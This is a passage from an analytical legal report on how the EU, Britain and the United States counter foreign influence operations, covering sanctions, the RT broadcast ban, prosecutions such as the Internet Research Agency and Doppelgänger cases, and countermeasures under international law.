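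Coordination helps because a listed person can otherwise keep money in countries that have not listed them. Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 agency employees whom the EU named in November, and the EU added Pravfond in April 2026, four months after Britain. Such delays give anyone with money abroad ample time to move it.

British courts give ministers considerable discretion over sanctions. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court voted four to one to uphold sanctions on Eugene Shvidler, a businessman and British citizen. The majority thought judges should largely leave it to ministers to decide whether an asset freeze will put useful pressure on Russia.

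| | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Executive Order 13848, which the president renews each year | Decision 2024/2643 and its matching regulation | 2018 sanctions act and 2019 Russia regulations |
| Who qualifies | People involved in foreign interference in US elections, and bodies acting for them | People who carry out, support or benefit from Russian hybrid activities | People involved in destabilising Ukraine or supporting the Russian government |
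| Who decides | The Treasury, after consulting other departments | All 27 governments, unanimously | A minister |
| Evidence | Enough that a court would not call the decision arbitrary | A sufficiently solid factual basis | Reasonable grounds to suspect |
| Courts | Federal courts, which may rely on secret evidence | General Court, then Court of Justice | High Court, then appeal courts |

The EU's hybrid sanctions regime applies only to Russia, so the Council could not use it against a Chinese or Iranian campaign. It would have to use its cyber or human rights sanctions, whose criteria fit the hacking or repression that accompanies an influence operation much better than they fit the false stories themselves.

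### When sanctions need an excuse under international law

Most listings are retorsion, since no general rule requires a state to admit a foreign propagandist or let its banks serve him. The EU's decision makes an exception where a treaty requires admission, so a member state hosting a UN conference, for example, can still let in a listed official.

Freezing a private foreigner's money is slightly harder to justify, because customary law protects foreigners' property from expropriation and arbitrary treatment. A temporary freeze with published reasons and access to a court probably meets that standard, but one that lasted for decades with no real review might not.

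Investment treaties go further, commonly promising foreign investors fair treatment and the free transfer of funds. Several EU states have such treaties with Russia, some inherited from the Soviet Union. In 2024 the Russian billionaire Mikhail Fridman started an arbitration against Luxembourg over his frozen assets. The staff of a propaganda contractor are unlikely to have foreign investments large enough to justify a claim, but the owner of a media group may.

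Trade treaties matter mainly for broadcast bans, because broadcasting is a service and both Russia and the EU belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules allow a member to take measures it considers necessary for its essential security in wartime or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit, a WTO panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed but left the choice of measures largely to the government. The EU could easily cite the war in Ukraine as such an emergency. A government would have a harder case if it banned another state's broadcasters solely because of an influence operation, when relations between the two states were no more than ordinarily tense.

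Security exceptions vary from treaty to treaty, so governments cannot assume they will apply. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the ICJ found that the United States had breached a 1955 friendship treaty with Iran through its treatment of Iranian companies. The treaty had an exception for measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the Court held that the United States had not shown that its measures were necessary.

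A state's own property has the strongest protection. International law shields it, and especially central bank reserves, from foreign courts. Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity also covers a freeze that a government orders without a court. When Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, some defenders of the freeze argued that immunity did not apply, and others that the freeze was a lawful countermeasure against the invasion. The countermeasure argument would seldom work for an influence operation, because even if the target state could show a breach of international law, it would have to justify freezing a country's reserves as a proportionate response to something like a network of fake news sites.

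Sanctioning the Social Design Agency does not raise questions of immunity, because the agency is a company. Sanctions on a state-owned broadcaster's commercial property generally do not either, but sanctions on an embassy's bank account do.

Secondary sanctions raise a different problem because they penalise a bank in a third country for dealings that may be legal there. The EU has long objected that some American measures of this type exceed the limits of US jurisdiction. Russia and China call all sanctions without UN Security Council approval unlawful. The General Assembly regularly passes non-binding resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", usually over Western opposition.

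No legal excuse available to a state can justify violating a listed person's human rights. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, countermeasures may not affect a state's obligations to protect fundamental human rights. If freezing a journalist's bank account in Berlin breaches his freedom of expression, Germany could not justify the breach by proving that Russia ran an influence operation.

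### The ban on RT

On 2 March 2022, a week after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RT, including RT's French, German, Spanish and English services. The ban covers cable, satellite, internet providers and video platforms, and anyone who helps distribute the content. Later rounds of sanctions added other Russian channels. Unlike a sanctions listing, which stops people from paying a broadcaster, the ban was meant to stop audiences from seeing it.

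RT France was the only broadcaster to go to court over the ban. It claimed that the Council had infringed its rights of defence, its freedom of expression, its freedom to run a business and the rule against discrimination by nationality. The General Court rejected the case on 27 July 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Russian invasion of Ukraine, General Court of EU rejects RT France’s request*, this took a record four months and 19 days.

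Mastroianni (2026), a judge of the General Court from 2019 to 2025, sets out the Court's reasoning in *Freedom of information and the European Union's competences*. The Court accepted that the ban restricted freedom of expression and then applied the EU Charter's conditions for a lawful restriction. It found that the ban had a clear legal basis and that its consequences were foreseeable for a broadcaster that behaved as RT France had. The ban left the essence of free expression intact because it was temporary and RT France could still produce programmes and show them outside the EU. The Court also found that the ban served two legitimate aims, protecting public order and security in the EU and putting pressure on Russia to end the war.

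The last condition was proportionality, which depended on the evidence. The Council had submitted examples of RT France's output, and the Court found them concrete, precise and consistent enough to show that the channel had supported Russia's policy towards Ukraine before the invasion and justified the attack afterwards. The Court also relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war.

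RT France later withdrew its appeal, so the Court of Justice never examined the reasoning. Later events also undermined the argument that the channel could carry on elsewhere. In January 2023 France froze RT France's bank accounts under EU sanctions, and the company announced that it was closing. The freeze did more damage than the broadcast ban because the company needed to pay staff in Paris.

The scope of the judgment is disputed. Mastroianni thinks the war obviously influenced the ruling and warns against letting it weaken freedom of information more generally. The ban was also easier to defend because RT France belonged to a state-funded network that broadcast openly under a known name. A court might view the same measure differently if the Council applied it in peacetime to a small website whose links to a foreign government were in doubt.

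Later cases concern the people who carry the content. In *Case T‑307/22* (2025), three Dutch internet providers argued that the ban infringed their own rights and those of the public, and the General Court dismissed their claim. A criminal court in Saarbrücken has asked the Court of Justice whether the ban also binds private individuals who run a website without making money from it. In February 2026 the Court's Advocate General advised that it does, though the opinion does not bind the judges. On that view, someone who reposts RT videos on a hobby blog may be breaking EU sanctions law.

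The hybrid regime has its own broadcast ban, which the Council can apply to any outlet it adds to a dedicated list. But a list of outlets works poorly against covert operations. When operators clone a newspaper's website or invent a local news service, internet providers cannot recognise the content by name. AI makes such sites easier to replace, so a provider could spend its time blocking domains the operators have already abandoned.

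Britain reached a similar result through its broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, which revoked RT's licence in March 2022 after deciding that the licence holder was not fit and proper to hold it. The United States has sanctioned RT but has no comparable ban on its content. The emergency powers act does not allow the president to restrict the import of information, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the US Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post. If the US government copied the EU's ban, it would face a constitutional challenge and probably lose.

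Banning outlets also invites retaliation. In June 2024, after the EU suspended four more Russian-linked outlets, Russia blocked access to 81 European outlets. Russia had already restricted independent news at home, so it probably gave up less than the EU states did.

### Commentators living in Europe

The Council now sanctions individuals for what they publish or say on air, including people who live in the EU. GIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Geneva, protested to the Council against the sanctions on six Europeans listed since May 2025: the Swiss citizens Jacques Baud and Nathalie Yamb, the French-Russian businessman Xavier Moreau, and the Germans Hüseyin Doğru, Alina Lipp and Thomas Röper.

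Baud is a former Swiss army colonel and analyst who lives in Brussels. The Council of the EU described him as a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and a "mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda". It gave the example of his claim that Ukraine had orchestrated its own invasion to join NATO. That claim is absurd, but the Council does not allege in the published passage that Russia paid or instructed him.

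Doğru, a journalist in Berlin, founded the outlet red. The Council alleged that red had financial and organisational links to Russian state media and had spread false information to sow discord in Germany, partly through its coverage of pro-Palestinian protests. Doğru denies working for Russia. Butylin (2026) reports in *ЕС продолжает “охоту на ведьм”*, a *Berliner Zeitung* article, that the EU refused to take him off the list in October 2026. The article appeared in translation on InoSMI, a Russian state-owned site with a stake in the story.

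On 24 September 2026, the Council of the EU sanctioned Xenia Fedorova, the former head of RT France and later a commentator in French media, for information manipulation (*Russian hybrid threats*, 2026). Two months later it sanctioned Chay Bowes, an Irish correspondent for RT, whom it accused of amplifying Storm-1516.

Critics object that the EU is punishing legal speech without a trial. None of these listings required a conviction, and most of what the commentators published would not be a crime. Yet the consequences can be harsher than a criminal fine. A newspaper cannot lawfully pay a listed columnist, and a friend who covers his rent without official permission may commit an offence, because EU states must treat serious breaches of sanctions as crimes. Others may refuse him even lawful dealings to avoid trouble.

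The vague criteria strengthen the objection. The regime does not define information manipulation. The reasons for the December 2024 listings repeatedly accuse people of "coordinated" manipulation, but in May 2025 the Council removed that word from the criterion. Coordination was what best distinguished an operation from a person with an opinion, so the change makes it easier to list a commentator who works alone.

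The EU's defenders reply that sanctions target contributions to a hostile state's campaign. Kallas says Russian manipulation is industrial in scale and depends on many media figures, and stresses that the Council publishes its reasons, provides its evidence on request and answers to independent courts. Listed people also remain legally free to speak. Because most foreign information manipulation breaks no criminal law, waiting for a conviction would often mean doing nothing.

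Human rights law gives some support to sanctions and broadcast bans. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states might have to protect elections against foreign disinformation if it threatened the very essence of the right to free elections. But such a duty would not determine whose bank accounts a government may freeze. The ruling would support action against a network of fake news outlets more readily than action against a guest on a broadcast.

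Courts have upheld sanctions on propagandists, though under other regimes and on stronger facts. In 2017 the EU's General Court upheld the listing of Dmitry Kiselev, whom Vladimir Putin had appointed by decree to run a state news agency. In 2024 the High Court in London upheld Britain's sanctions on Graham Phillips, a British video blogger who had made pro-Russian films in occupied Ukraine. Phillips's case is the closer precedent for the Europeans on the EU's list, because he was a citizen of the state that sanctioned him and held no Russian office. But he was filming in a war zone, so sanctions on him were easier for a government to defend than sanctions on an analyst giving interviews from Brussels.

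The objection has little force against the listings of Kureev, who placed articles for money as an FSB officer, and Prizenko, who organised people to deface streets. It has some force against Doğru's listing, which depends on how well the Council can prove the links it alleges. Baud's listing looks the most vulnerable, at least on the published reasons. The reasoning in MegaFon also fits him poorly, because a commentator with a current account has much less to move abroad than a telecoms company, and the Council could freeze the account first and hear him promptly afterwards.

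No court appears to have decided whether the hybrid regime's listings based on speech are lawful. Moreau's case came closest, but the General Court dismissed his application in March 2026 because he had filed it too late (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*). Applicants generally have two months and ten days to file. He can still ask the Council to reconsider and challenge a refusal, or challenge a later decision that keeps him on the list. In either case, the judges could examine whether his commentary justified his listing.

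## Criminal charges and seizure of domains and accounts

A state can sanction a propagandist who has committed no crime, but prosecutors need an offence to charge. A general US law against lying to voters about politics would probably be unconstitutional. US prosecutors therefore charge operators for things they do to run the operation, such as lying on a visa form, hiding a payment, copying a newspaper's logo or renting a web address for an organisation under sanctions. They have relied mainly on six kinds of charge.

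| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | An agreement to obstruct a federal agency's lawful work by deceit, and a step towards carrying it out | Deceiving voters alone is not enough |
| Unregistered foreign agency | Work in the United States for a foreign principal without registering or notifying the attorney general | Operators who stay abroad may never act inside the country |
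| Sanctions breach | A wilful breach, such as causing an American company to serve a listed person | The Treasury must already have listed someone involved |
| Money laundering | Moving money into or out of the United States to promote certain other crimes | Prosecutors need one of those other crimes |
| Trademark crime | Trading under a copy of a registered mark that is likely to confuse people | Invented news brands copy no mark |
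| Threats and harassment | Threats, or conduct meant to intimidate or harass a particular person | The public as a whole is not a victim |

### The Internet Research Agency

In February 2018 a grand jury in Washington indicted 13 Russians and three Russian companies over the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg firm that ran fake American accounts on social media. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment*, the agency employed hundreds of people, more than 80 of whom worked on the American project by July 2016. Its main funder was Concord, a group of companies controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. By September 2016 the agency was submitting monthly budgets of more than $1.25 million to Concord, which also covered work aimed at audiences in Russia and other countries.

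The main count of the eight-count indictment charged all the defendants with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It concerned three federal agencies that need truthful information from foreigners: the Federal Election Commission, which collects reports of election spending; the Justice Department, which registers foreign agents; and the State Department, which issues visas. Two employees of the Russian agency hid their employer on visa applications and then spent about three weeks in June 2014 gathering material in at least nine states. Prosecutors also charged some defendants with identity theft and with wire and bank fraud. None of the counts was for election interference as such, and prosecutors did not allege that the Russian agency had changed the result, as the ABA Journal's *Special counsel indicts 13 Russian nationals over 2016 election interference* noted.

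Concord objected that no statute forbids interfering in an election. Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected the argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018). She held that agreeing to obstruct an agency by deceit is a crime even if neither the aim nor the methods would otherwise be illegal, but that silence counts as deceit only if the law required the person to speak. She also read the charge more narrowly than prosecutors sometimes described it, as covering the three agencies' disclosure rules but not the electoral process in general.

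This reading makes the charge harder to use against many current operations. The Internet Research Agency bought political advertisements, sent people to the United States and paid Americans to join rallies. An operator who stays in Moscow, opens free accounts and has a language model write the posts may never need to deal with any of the three agencies. Prosecutors could still argue that the operator hid spending the law requires people to report, but there would be much less of it.

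The Concord case went badly for the government even though it won the legal argument. Concord hired American lawyers, who pleaded not guilty, but sent no executive to court. As a defendant, it had the right to see evidence, and The Daily Beast reported that information shared with it appeared in Russian troll posts mocking the investigation. The company also refused to comply with subpoenas. In March 2020, the Justice Department asked to drop the charge. *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm* (Jurecic, 2020) quotes the department's description of Concord as having "no presence in the United States and no exposure to meaningful punishment". The motion also cited the risk of exposing law enforcement's methods, and Courthouse News reported that Friedrich granted it within hours.

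She dismissed the count with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring it again. The order, reproduced in emptywheel's *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War against DOJ* (2020), covered only the two Concord companies. The charges against the agency and the 13 individuals remained. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in 2023 without facing trial.

Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them*, saw the outcome as a new challenge to the American strategy of charging foreign hackers. The problem seems narrower, because a company can send lawyers to demand evidence while its owner stays safely at home, but an individual normally has to appear in court and risk prison to do the same. Prosecutors can avoid most of the danger by charging individuals and leaving the Treasury to sanction their companies.

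One person, Richard Pinedo, did go to prison. He was a Californian who sold bank account numbers online, and he pleaded guilty to identity fraud after some of them reached the Russian operators. He served six months and apparently did not know who his customers were.

### Chinese police officers

Harassment is easier to prosecute than propaganda because it has an identifiable victim. In April 2023 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with conspiring to send threats and to harass people in the United States. The Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* describes a Beijing task force, the "912 Special Project Working Group", that ran thousands of fake accounts.

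Much of the group's output was ordinary propaganda about Hong Kong, the war in Ukraine or American race relations, which would have been hard to charge on its own. The criminal case rests on what the officers allegedly did to particular people. Under a standing order from headquarters, they made death threats against a well-known critic of the Chinese government. They also broke into a pro-democracy activist's video meeting with loud music, screams and threats. Investigators obtained a guide that taught new members to open accounts with temporary email addresses and keep their posts from looking like a flood.

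Charging 34 named officers did not end this kind of work. More than two years later, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on campaigns with methods similar to the group's.

A second complaint brought the total to 40 officers (Schmitz, 2023, *Justice Department Charges 40 Chinese Agents in Transnational Repression Scheme*). Most were believed to be in China, and Time reported that police had arrested none. The same day, the FBI arrested two New York residents accused of running an unofficial Chinese police station in Manhattan. One of them, Chen Jinping, pleaded guilty in December 2024 to conspiring to act as an illegal agent of China.

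### Seizing web addresses

Prosecutors who cannot arrest an operator can sometimes seize the operator's tools. To seize a web domain, they only need to show a judge probable cause to connect it with a crime. The judge then orders the American company that controls the domain to hand it over, and visitors to the site see a government notice instead.

In July 2024, the Justice Department made its first seizure of domains used by an influence operation built on generative AI. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised the development of software that created fictitious people, many of them supposedly American, and posted on X as them. An officer of Russia's FSB used the software through a private organisation he had set up with the Kremlin's approval and money. The software registered its accounts through email servers that depended on two domains from an American provider.

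The FBI seized those two domains. It also obtained a warrant to search 968 accounts on X but did not seize them. X had already removed many of the accounts and voluntarily suspended the rest. X needed no warrant because it could act under its terms of service, and it could remove every account at once.

The legal argument depended on the FSB already being under Treasury sanctions, which meant that supplying it with domains broke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and paying for them was money laundering. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies also published technical details of the software to help platforms find other copies, and publishing them may have been more useful than the seizure.

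Two months later prosecutors used the same argument, set out in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), to seize 32 Doppelgänger domains. The Treasury had sanctioned Sergei Kiriyenko of Russia's Presidential Administration in 2021, and the Social Design Agency and its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, in March 2024. People working for them rented most of the domains from American companies, without the Treasury's permission and with money sent from abroad. Under US law, sending money into the country to promote a sanctions breach is money laundering, even if the money was earned legally, and the government can confiscate property involved in it.

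A sanctions breach is a crime only if it is wilful, so evidence that Gambashidze knew he was on the sanctions list helped the case against him. FBI agents told an American relative of his about the listing on the day the Treasury announced it. Two weeks later the relative confirmed having discussed it with Gambashidze, who had said "what they say about me is not completely true". A listing that by itself has little effect on a Moscow contractor can therefore make his next routine purchase from an American company a crime.

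Prosecutors also cited trademark crime for some of the domains. One site copied The Washington Post's logo, page design, and the name and photograph of a real reporter, and its links led back to the genuine site. Trademark law fits awkwardly because the offence requires trading for commercial advantage or financial gain, and Doppelgänger published its articles for free. The statute defines financial gain to include the expected receipt of anything of value, but prosecutors still used the trademark offence only as a secondary ground. It could not cover Recent Reliable News, because the operators had invented that brand.

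No defendant was in court to dispute the government's claims. The judge relied on an FBI agent's affidavit, and anyone who wanted the domains back would have had to come forward as their owner. But the government published the affidavit, which quotes at length from Gambashidze's own notes on at least 20 meetings with the Presidential Administration. Few governments have published evidence of this quality when accusing another state.

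Like the listing of a server, a seizure leaves the operators free to set up elsewhere, as Doppelgänger's operators soon did. The FBI also has to know which addresses to ask for, and Doppelgänger's were hard to find because typing in the basic address usually led to a blank or error page. The fake article appeared only through the full link the operators had posted on social media.

### The RT employees and their American company

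On the day of the Doppelgänger seizures, prosecutors in New York announced charges against two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva. According to the Justice Department's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, RT sent about $9.7 million to a company in Tennessee between October 2023 and August 2024, nearly 90% of the money the company received. The money came through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, often with notes describing it as payment for electronics, including a $318,800 transfer labeled as payment for iPhones.

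CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identified the company as Tenet Media. Prosecutors alleged that Tenet hired two well-known commentators without telling them where the money came from. Its nearly 2,000 videos drew more than 16 million views on YouTube, far more than most AI-generated campaigns get, so hiring real people with real followers still seems to be worth the money.

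Most of what the commentators said about immigration or inflation was legal. The charge was conspiracy to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. FARA does not ban propaganda, so if the company had registered and disclosed RT's role, it could have published much the same videos, though probably to a smaller audience.

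The FARA charge carries up to five years in prison, and the money laundering conspiracy charge carries up to 20. Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva were both at large. Prosecutors did not charge the company's founders in that indictment, although they had never registered as foreign agents and were much easier to arrest.

### Britain's foreign interference offence

In Britain, deceiving people on behalf of a foreign power can itself be a crime. Under section 13 of the National Security Act 2023, a person commits foreign interference by engaging in prohibited conduct for a foreign power, either intending to produce a harmful effect or being reckless as to whether it will. Harmful effects include interfering with how people take part in British politics. Prohibited conduct includes coercion and misrepresentation, whether of one's identity or of events. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

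An operator in London who ran accounts posing as British voters for Russia during an election would fit this offence well. Prosecutors would not have to find a false visa form or an unlicensed payment. The required link to a foreign state is also much looser than the "effective control" test in international law, since it is enough that the state helped to pay for the conduct. The defendant must have known, or be someone who reasonably ought to have known, of the link.

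The offence also has a use in platform regulation, which may prove more important. Britain's Online Safety Act treats foreign interference as a priority offence, so large platforms must assess the risk of it and act against such content, whether or not police ever identify the operator. The drawback is that moderators must judge, usually without access to intelligence, whether a misleading account is run for a foreign state or belongs to a rude, anonymous user with no such link.

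Early prosecutions involved physical acts more than online posts. In May 2024, British prosecutors charged three men with foreign interference over an alleged forced entry into a home, in a case about surveillance for Hong Kong's authorities.

### Convictions in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent convictions in Europe have come under older, simpler laws. Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament who once led Reform UK in Wales, admitted taking bribes to make statements favourable to Russia in speeches and interviews. In November 2025 a London court sentenced him to ten and a half years in prison. Prosecutors could not have used the 2023 offence because the payments dated from 2018 and 2019.

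In August 2025 a Moldovan court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, governor of the Gagauzia region, to seven years in prison for channelling undeclared Russian money to a political party. In October a Paris court convicted four Bulgarians, one in his absence, over red handprints painted on the city's Holocaust memorial, and sentenced them to between two and four years. French investigators linked the vandalism to a Russian effort to stir up division.

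In the United States, Yaoning Sun, a Californian who had worked on a city council candidate's campaign, agreed in October 2025 to plead guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. All these cases involved people who lived in or had travelled to the country concerned. Their crimes were bribery, illegal funding, vandalism and secret work for a foreign government, which investigators could prove without measuring how many people a post had persuaded.

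### Reaching people abroad

A state may generally apply its criminal law to acts committed abroad that have effects on its territory. The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 let Turkey try a French ship's officer for a collision that killed Turkish sailors, but it also bars a state from exercising its power on another's soil. The United States may therefore usually indict a Russian who deceives its agencies from Moscow, but it may not send officers there to arrest him.

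American statutes usually require some connection with the United States. The money laundering law applies to a foreigner if part of the conduct takes place in the United States and more than $10,000 is involved, and a few cheap domains might not cost that much. In the Doppelgänger case, agents also opened the fake Washington Post articles from the Philadelphia area, which helped establish that a court there could hear the case.

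An American judge can disable a .com site even if its operators, servers and readers are all in other countries, because the company that runs every .com address is in Virginia. Other governments lack this advantage. Germany, for example, would have to ask for American help or persuade the company that sold the address to cooperate. An operator can avoid an American seizure by using a Russian registrar and a .ru address, but few people would believe that a site with that address was an Ohio newspaper.

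Presidents, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from criminal proceedings in another country's courts while in office. In the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had violated a legal obligation to the Democratic Republic of the Congo merely by issuing and circulating a warrant for the serving Congolese foreign minister.

Other officials can claim immunity only for acts done in their official capacity. The Chinese police officers have an obvious argument for immunity, because prosecutors say they were following orders from headquarters. Stronger proof that an officer worked for the state supports both the state's responsibility and the officer's claim to immunity. States routinely try foreign spies caught on their own territory, which suggests that official immunity has limits. It is less clear whether those limits extend to an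 officer who never left Beijing.

US prosecutors have not treated immunity for official acts as an obstacle, and no court will have to decide the question as long as the officers stay in their own country. Contractors have a weaker claim to immunity. To call his work official, Gambashidze would have to agree that he acted for the Russian state, which Russia denies.

Extradition is the more immediate barrier. Neither Russia nor China extradites its own citizens, and neither has an extradition treaty with the United States. Defendants who travel to countries such as Greece or Thailand risk extradition, but courts there will normally grant it only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. Fraud and threats usually meet that condition, but failing to register as a foreign agent, though a convenient charge for US prosecutors, often does not.

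A defendant who does appear can demand evidence, as Concord did. American courts can let prosecutors replace classified documents with summaries, but if the judge thinks a summary is unfair, the government may have to choose between revealing a source and dropping the charge. AI companies could face a smaller version of the same problem. A defendant accused based on a provider's logs would want to know how the company linked the accounts to him, and other operators could learn from the answer what to avoid.

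### Charges by other governments

Any state can use its criminal law in this way. In October 2025 police in the Chinese city of Xiamen offered up to 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, for information on 18 people they described as officers in a Taiwanese military psychological warfare unit and accused of spreading disinformation and separatist propaganda. Since 2023 Hong Kong police have offered much larger rewards, mostly HK$1 million each, for activists living in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

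These cases are similar in legal form to the Brooklyn complaint, but there are good reasons to treat them differently. The Hong Kong activists are wanted largely for what they said openly, and a defendant in mainland China has little prospect of an independent trial. Western governments also run covert campaigns, however. During the pandemic the US military used fake accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines among Filipinos. A prosecutor in Manila or Beijing could build a case against the people who ran those accounts from much the same materials as the Internet Research Agency indictment.

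### The American retreat

On 5 February 2025, her first day in office, US Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had handled covert foreign campaigns against American politics. CyberScoop (2025) reported that she said she wanted to free resources and end "risks of further weaponization" of prosecutors' discretion. NBC Connecticut contrasted the decision with intelligence agencies' warnings that such operations were a growing threat.

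Bondi also limited criminal charges under FARA and a related law on agents of foreign governments to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage", according to FARA.us. The staff who enforce FARA were to focus on civil cases and guidance. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025), a literal reading of the limit on charges could exclude operations that put information into the United States instead of taking it out. The RT case would be an example. Breaches of FARA can also support a laundering charge, so the policy could discourage prosecutors from bringing either charge.

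It left most of the other charges unchanged. Its wording does not prevent another seizure like that of the Doppelgänger domains, which relied on sanctions and trademark law. Sun's plea shows that prosecutors still pursued some foreign agents. In September 2025 President Trump directed investigators to look for FARA violations, but he did so in a memorandum on domestic political violence that was aimed mainly at non-governmental organisations and their funders. The larger loss is probably the people who knew how to find these operations and whom to warn.

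The State Department withdrew too. Its Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the smaller office that had replaced it, arguing that it had helped to censor Americans. Republicans had made that complaint for years, chiefly about officials who passed lists of suspicious accounts to platforms. The complaint had some basis, since such lists could include Americans who merely shared the same opinions. But closing the offices also stopped work on accounts run from abroad.

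*Inside Trump’s Effort to “Take Over” the Midterm Elections* (Clark and Fifield, 2026) reports that by April 2026 at least 75 career staff had left federal posts that safeguarded elections. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports thousands of cuts in a much broader category, federal workers responsible for secure elections.

Trump did not deny that foreign states were a threat. In July 2026 he accused China of trying to influence the 2020 election, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) notes that the conduct he cited was legally acquiring voter rolls. In September he did not raise the matter publicly when Xi Jinping visited Washington, but he renewed the national emergency that underlies American sanctions for election interference.

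Less than three weeks before the November midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and companies was weakening while AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI were still removing foreign networks and publishing their findings, but they cannot issue warrants or bring criminal charges.

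The retreat is a matter of policy, so a later administration could reverse it without new legislation. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so they would have until late 2031 to charge crimes committed around the midterms. By then many of the fake accounts, payment records and server logs will be gone unless someone has asked for them to be preserved.

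## Countermeasures and cyber operations against the operators

A US court can order the seizure of a propaganda contractor's .com domain, but it cannot shut down a server in St Petersburg. A government that wants to shut down the server has to hack into it remotely, which many states would regard as a breach of Russia's sovereignty. The government then needs a justification under international law, and the most likely one is that the operation is a countermeasure.

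The rules on countermeasures are in Articles 22 and 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility. Article 22 excuses a valid countermeasure, and Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions.

Governments seldom call their actions countermeasures. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias 2024) gives the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument as a rare open example. The instrument lets the EU respond to economic pressure that breaches the rule of non-intervention. No government appears to have publicly justified a response to an influence operation as a countermeasure, so lawyers must reason from older disputes, notably the Air Services arbitration about airlines and the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case about the Danube.

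### The conditions

A state may take countermeasures only if the other state has already committed an internationally wrongful act. If it is mistaken about this, it breaches international law itself, although Dias notes suggestions that good faith might reduce its responsibility. In his Lieber Institute paper, Schmitt writes that countermeasures are unavailable until the wrongful conduct has begun, so a government that discovers a campaign being prepared cannot use them to prevent it.

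A government may aim a countermeasure only at the responsible state, but it has a wide choice of targets within that state. Schmitt thinks it could target an uninvolved ministry or even a private company's systems, which is useful when the guilty agency's own computers are too secure. But a countermeasure does not excuse a breach of duties to anyone else. If Russian operators rent a server in Kazakhstan, a government that breaks into it may violate Kazakhstan's rights, even though Russia is responsible for the operation.

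A foreign company that indirectly loses business because of a countermeasure has no complaint unless it had a right of its own. *Countermeasures*, which reprints the Commission's commentary with later rulings, includes a 2008 arbitration over a Mexican tax that hurt an American corn syrup producer. Mexico argued that the tax was a response to a US breach of a trade agreement. The tribunal held that the agreement gave the company rights of its own, which Mexico could not suspend because of US conduct.

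Countermeasures must aim to induce the other state to stop and to repair the damage. They cannot lawfully aim to punish, so a minister's promise to punish Russia could be used as evidence of an unlawful purpose. Cyber operations are harder to fit within this rule, because a state that disables a server ends the wrong itself instead of inducing the other government to end it. Dias argues that such direct action still counts, since it is sometimes the only way to secure compliance and is hard to separate from pressure. The opposite rule would be odd, because it would let a state ground another state's airline until a stream of false messages ended but not stop the messages directly.

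A countermeasure must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights it affected. The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* relies partly on a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France. France had refused to let Pan Am change to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris, and the United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted the American measure, although it was more severe economically, because they considered the principle at stake for American aviation policy as well as the airlines' losses.

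Hungary breached a treaty by abandoning its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river the two countries had in common.

As Schmitt points out, a state defending itself against an armed attack may do what is needed to end the attack, even if its response is more severe than the attack, but a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury. If a modest response fails to stop an influence campaign, the injured state therefore cannot keep escalating until something works.

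Before acting, the injured state must call on the other to stop and repair the wrong, announce its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. Costa Rica, in its position published on the Cyber Policy Portal, treats these steps as customary law and as a way to avoid escalation. However, an announcement can defeat the measure, for example by giving the other state time to move its money out of the injured state's banks. Article 52 therefore lets the injured state take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights without announcing them first. According to Schmitt, most states that have addressed the point for cyber operations, including France, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain and the United States, accept an exception for urgency. As written, the exception covers the announcement and the offer of talks but not the initial demand to stop.

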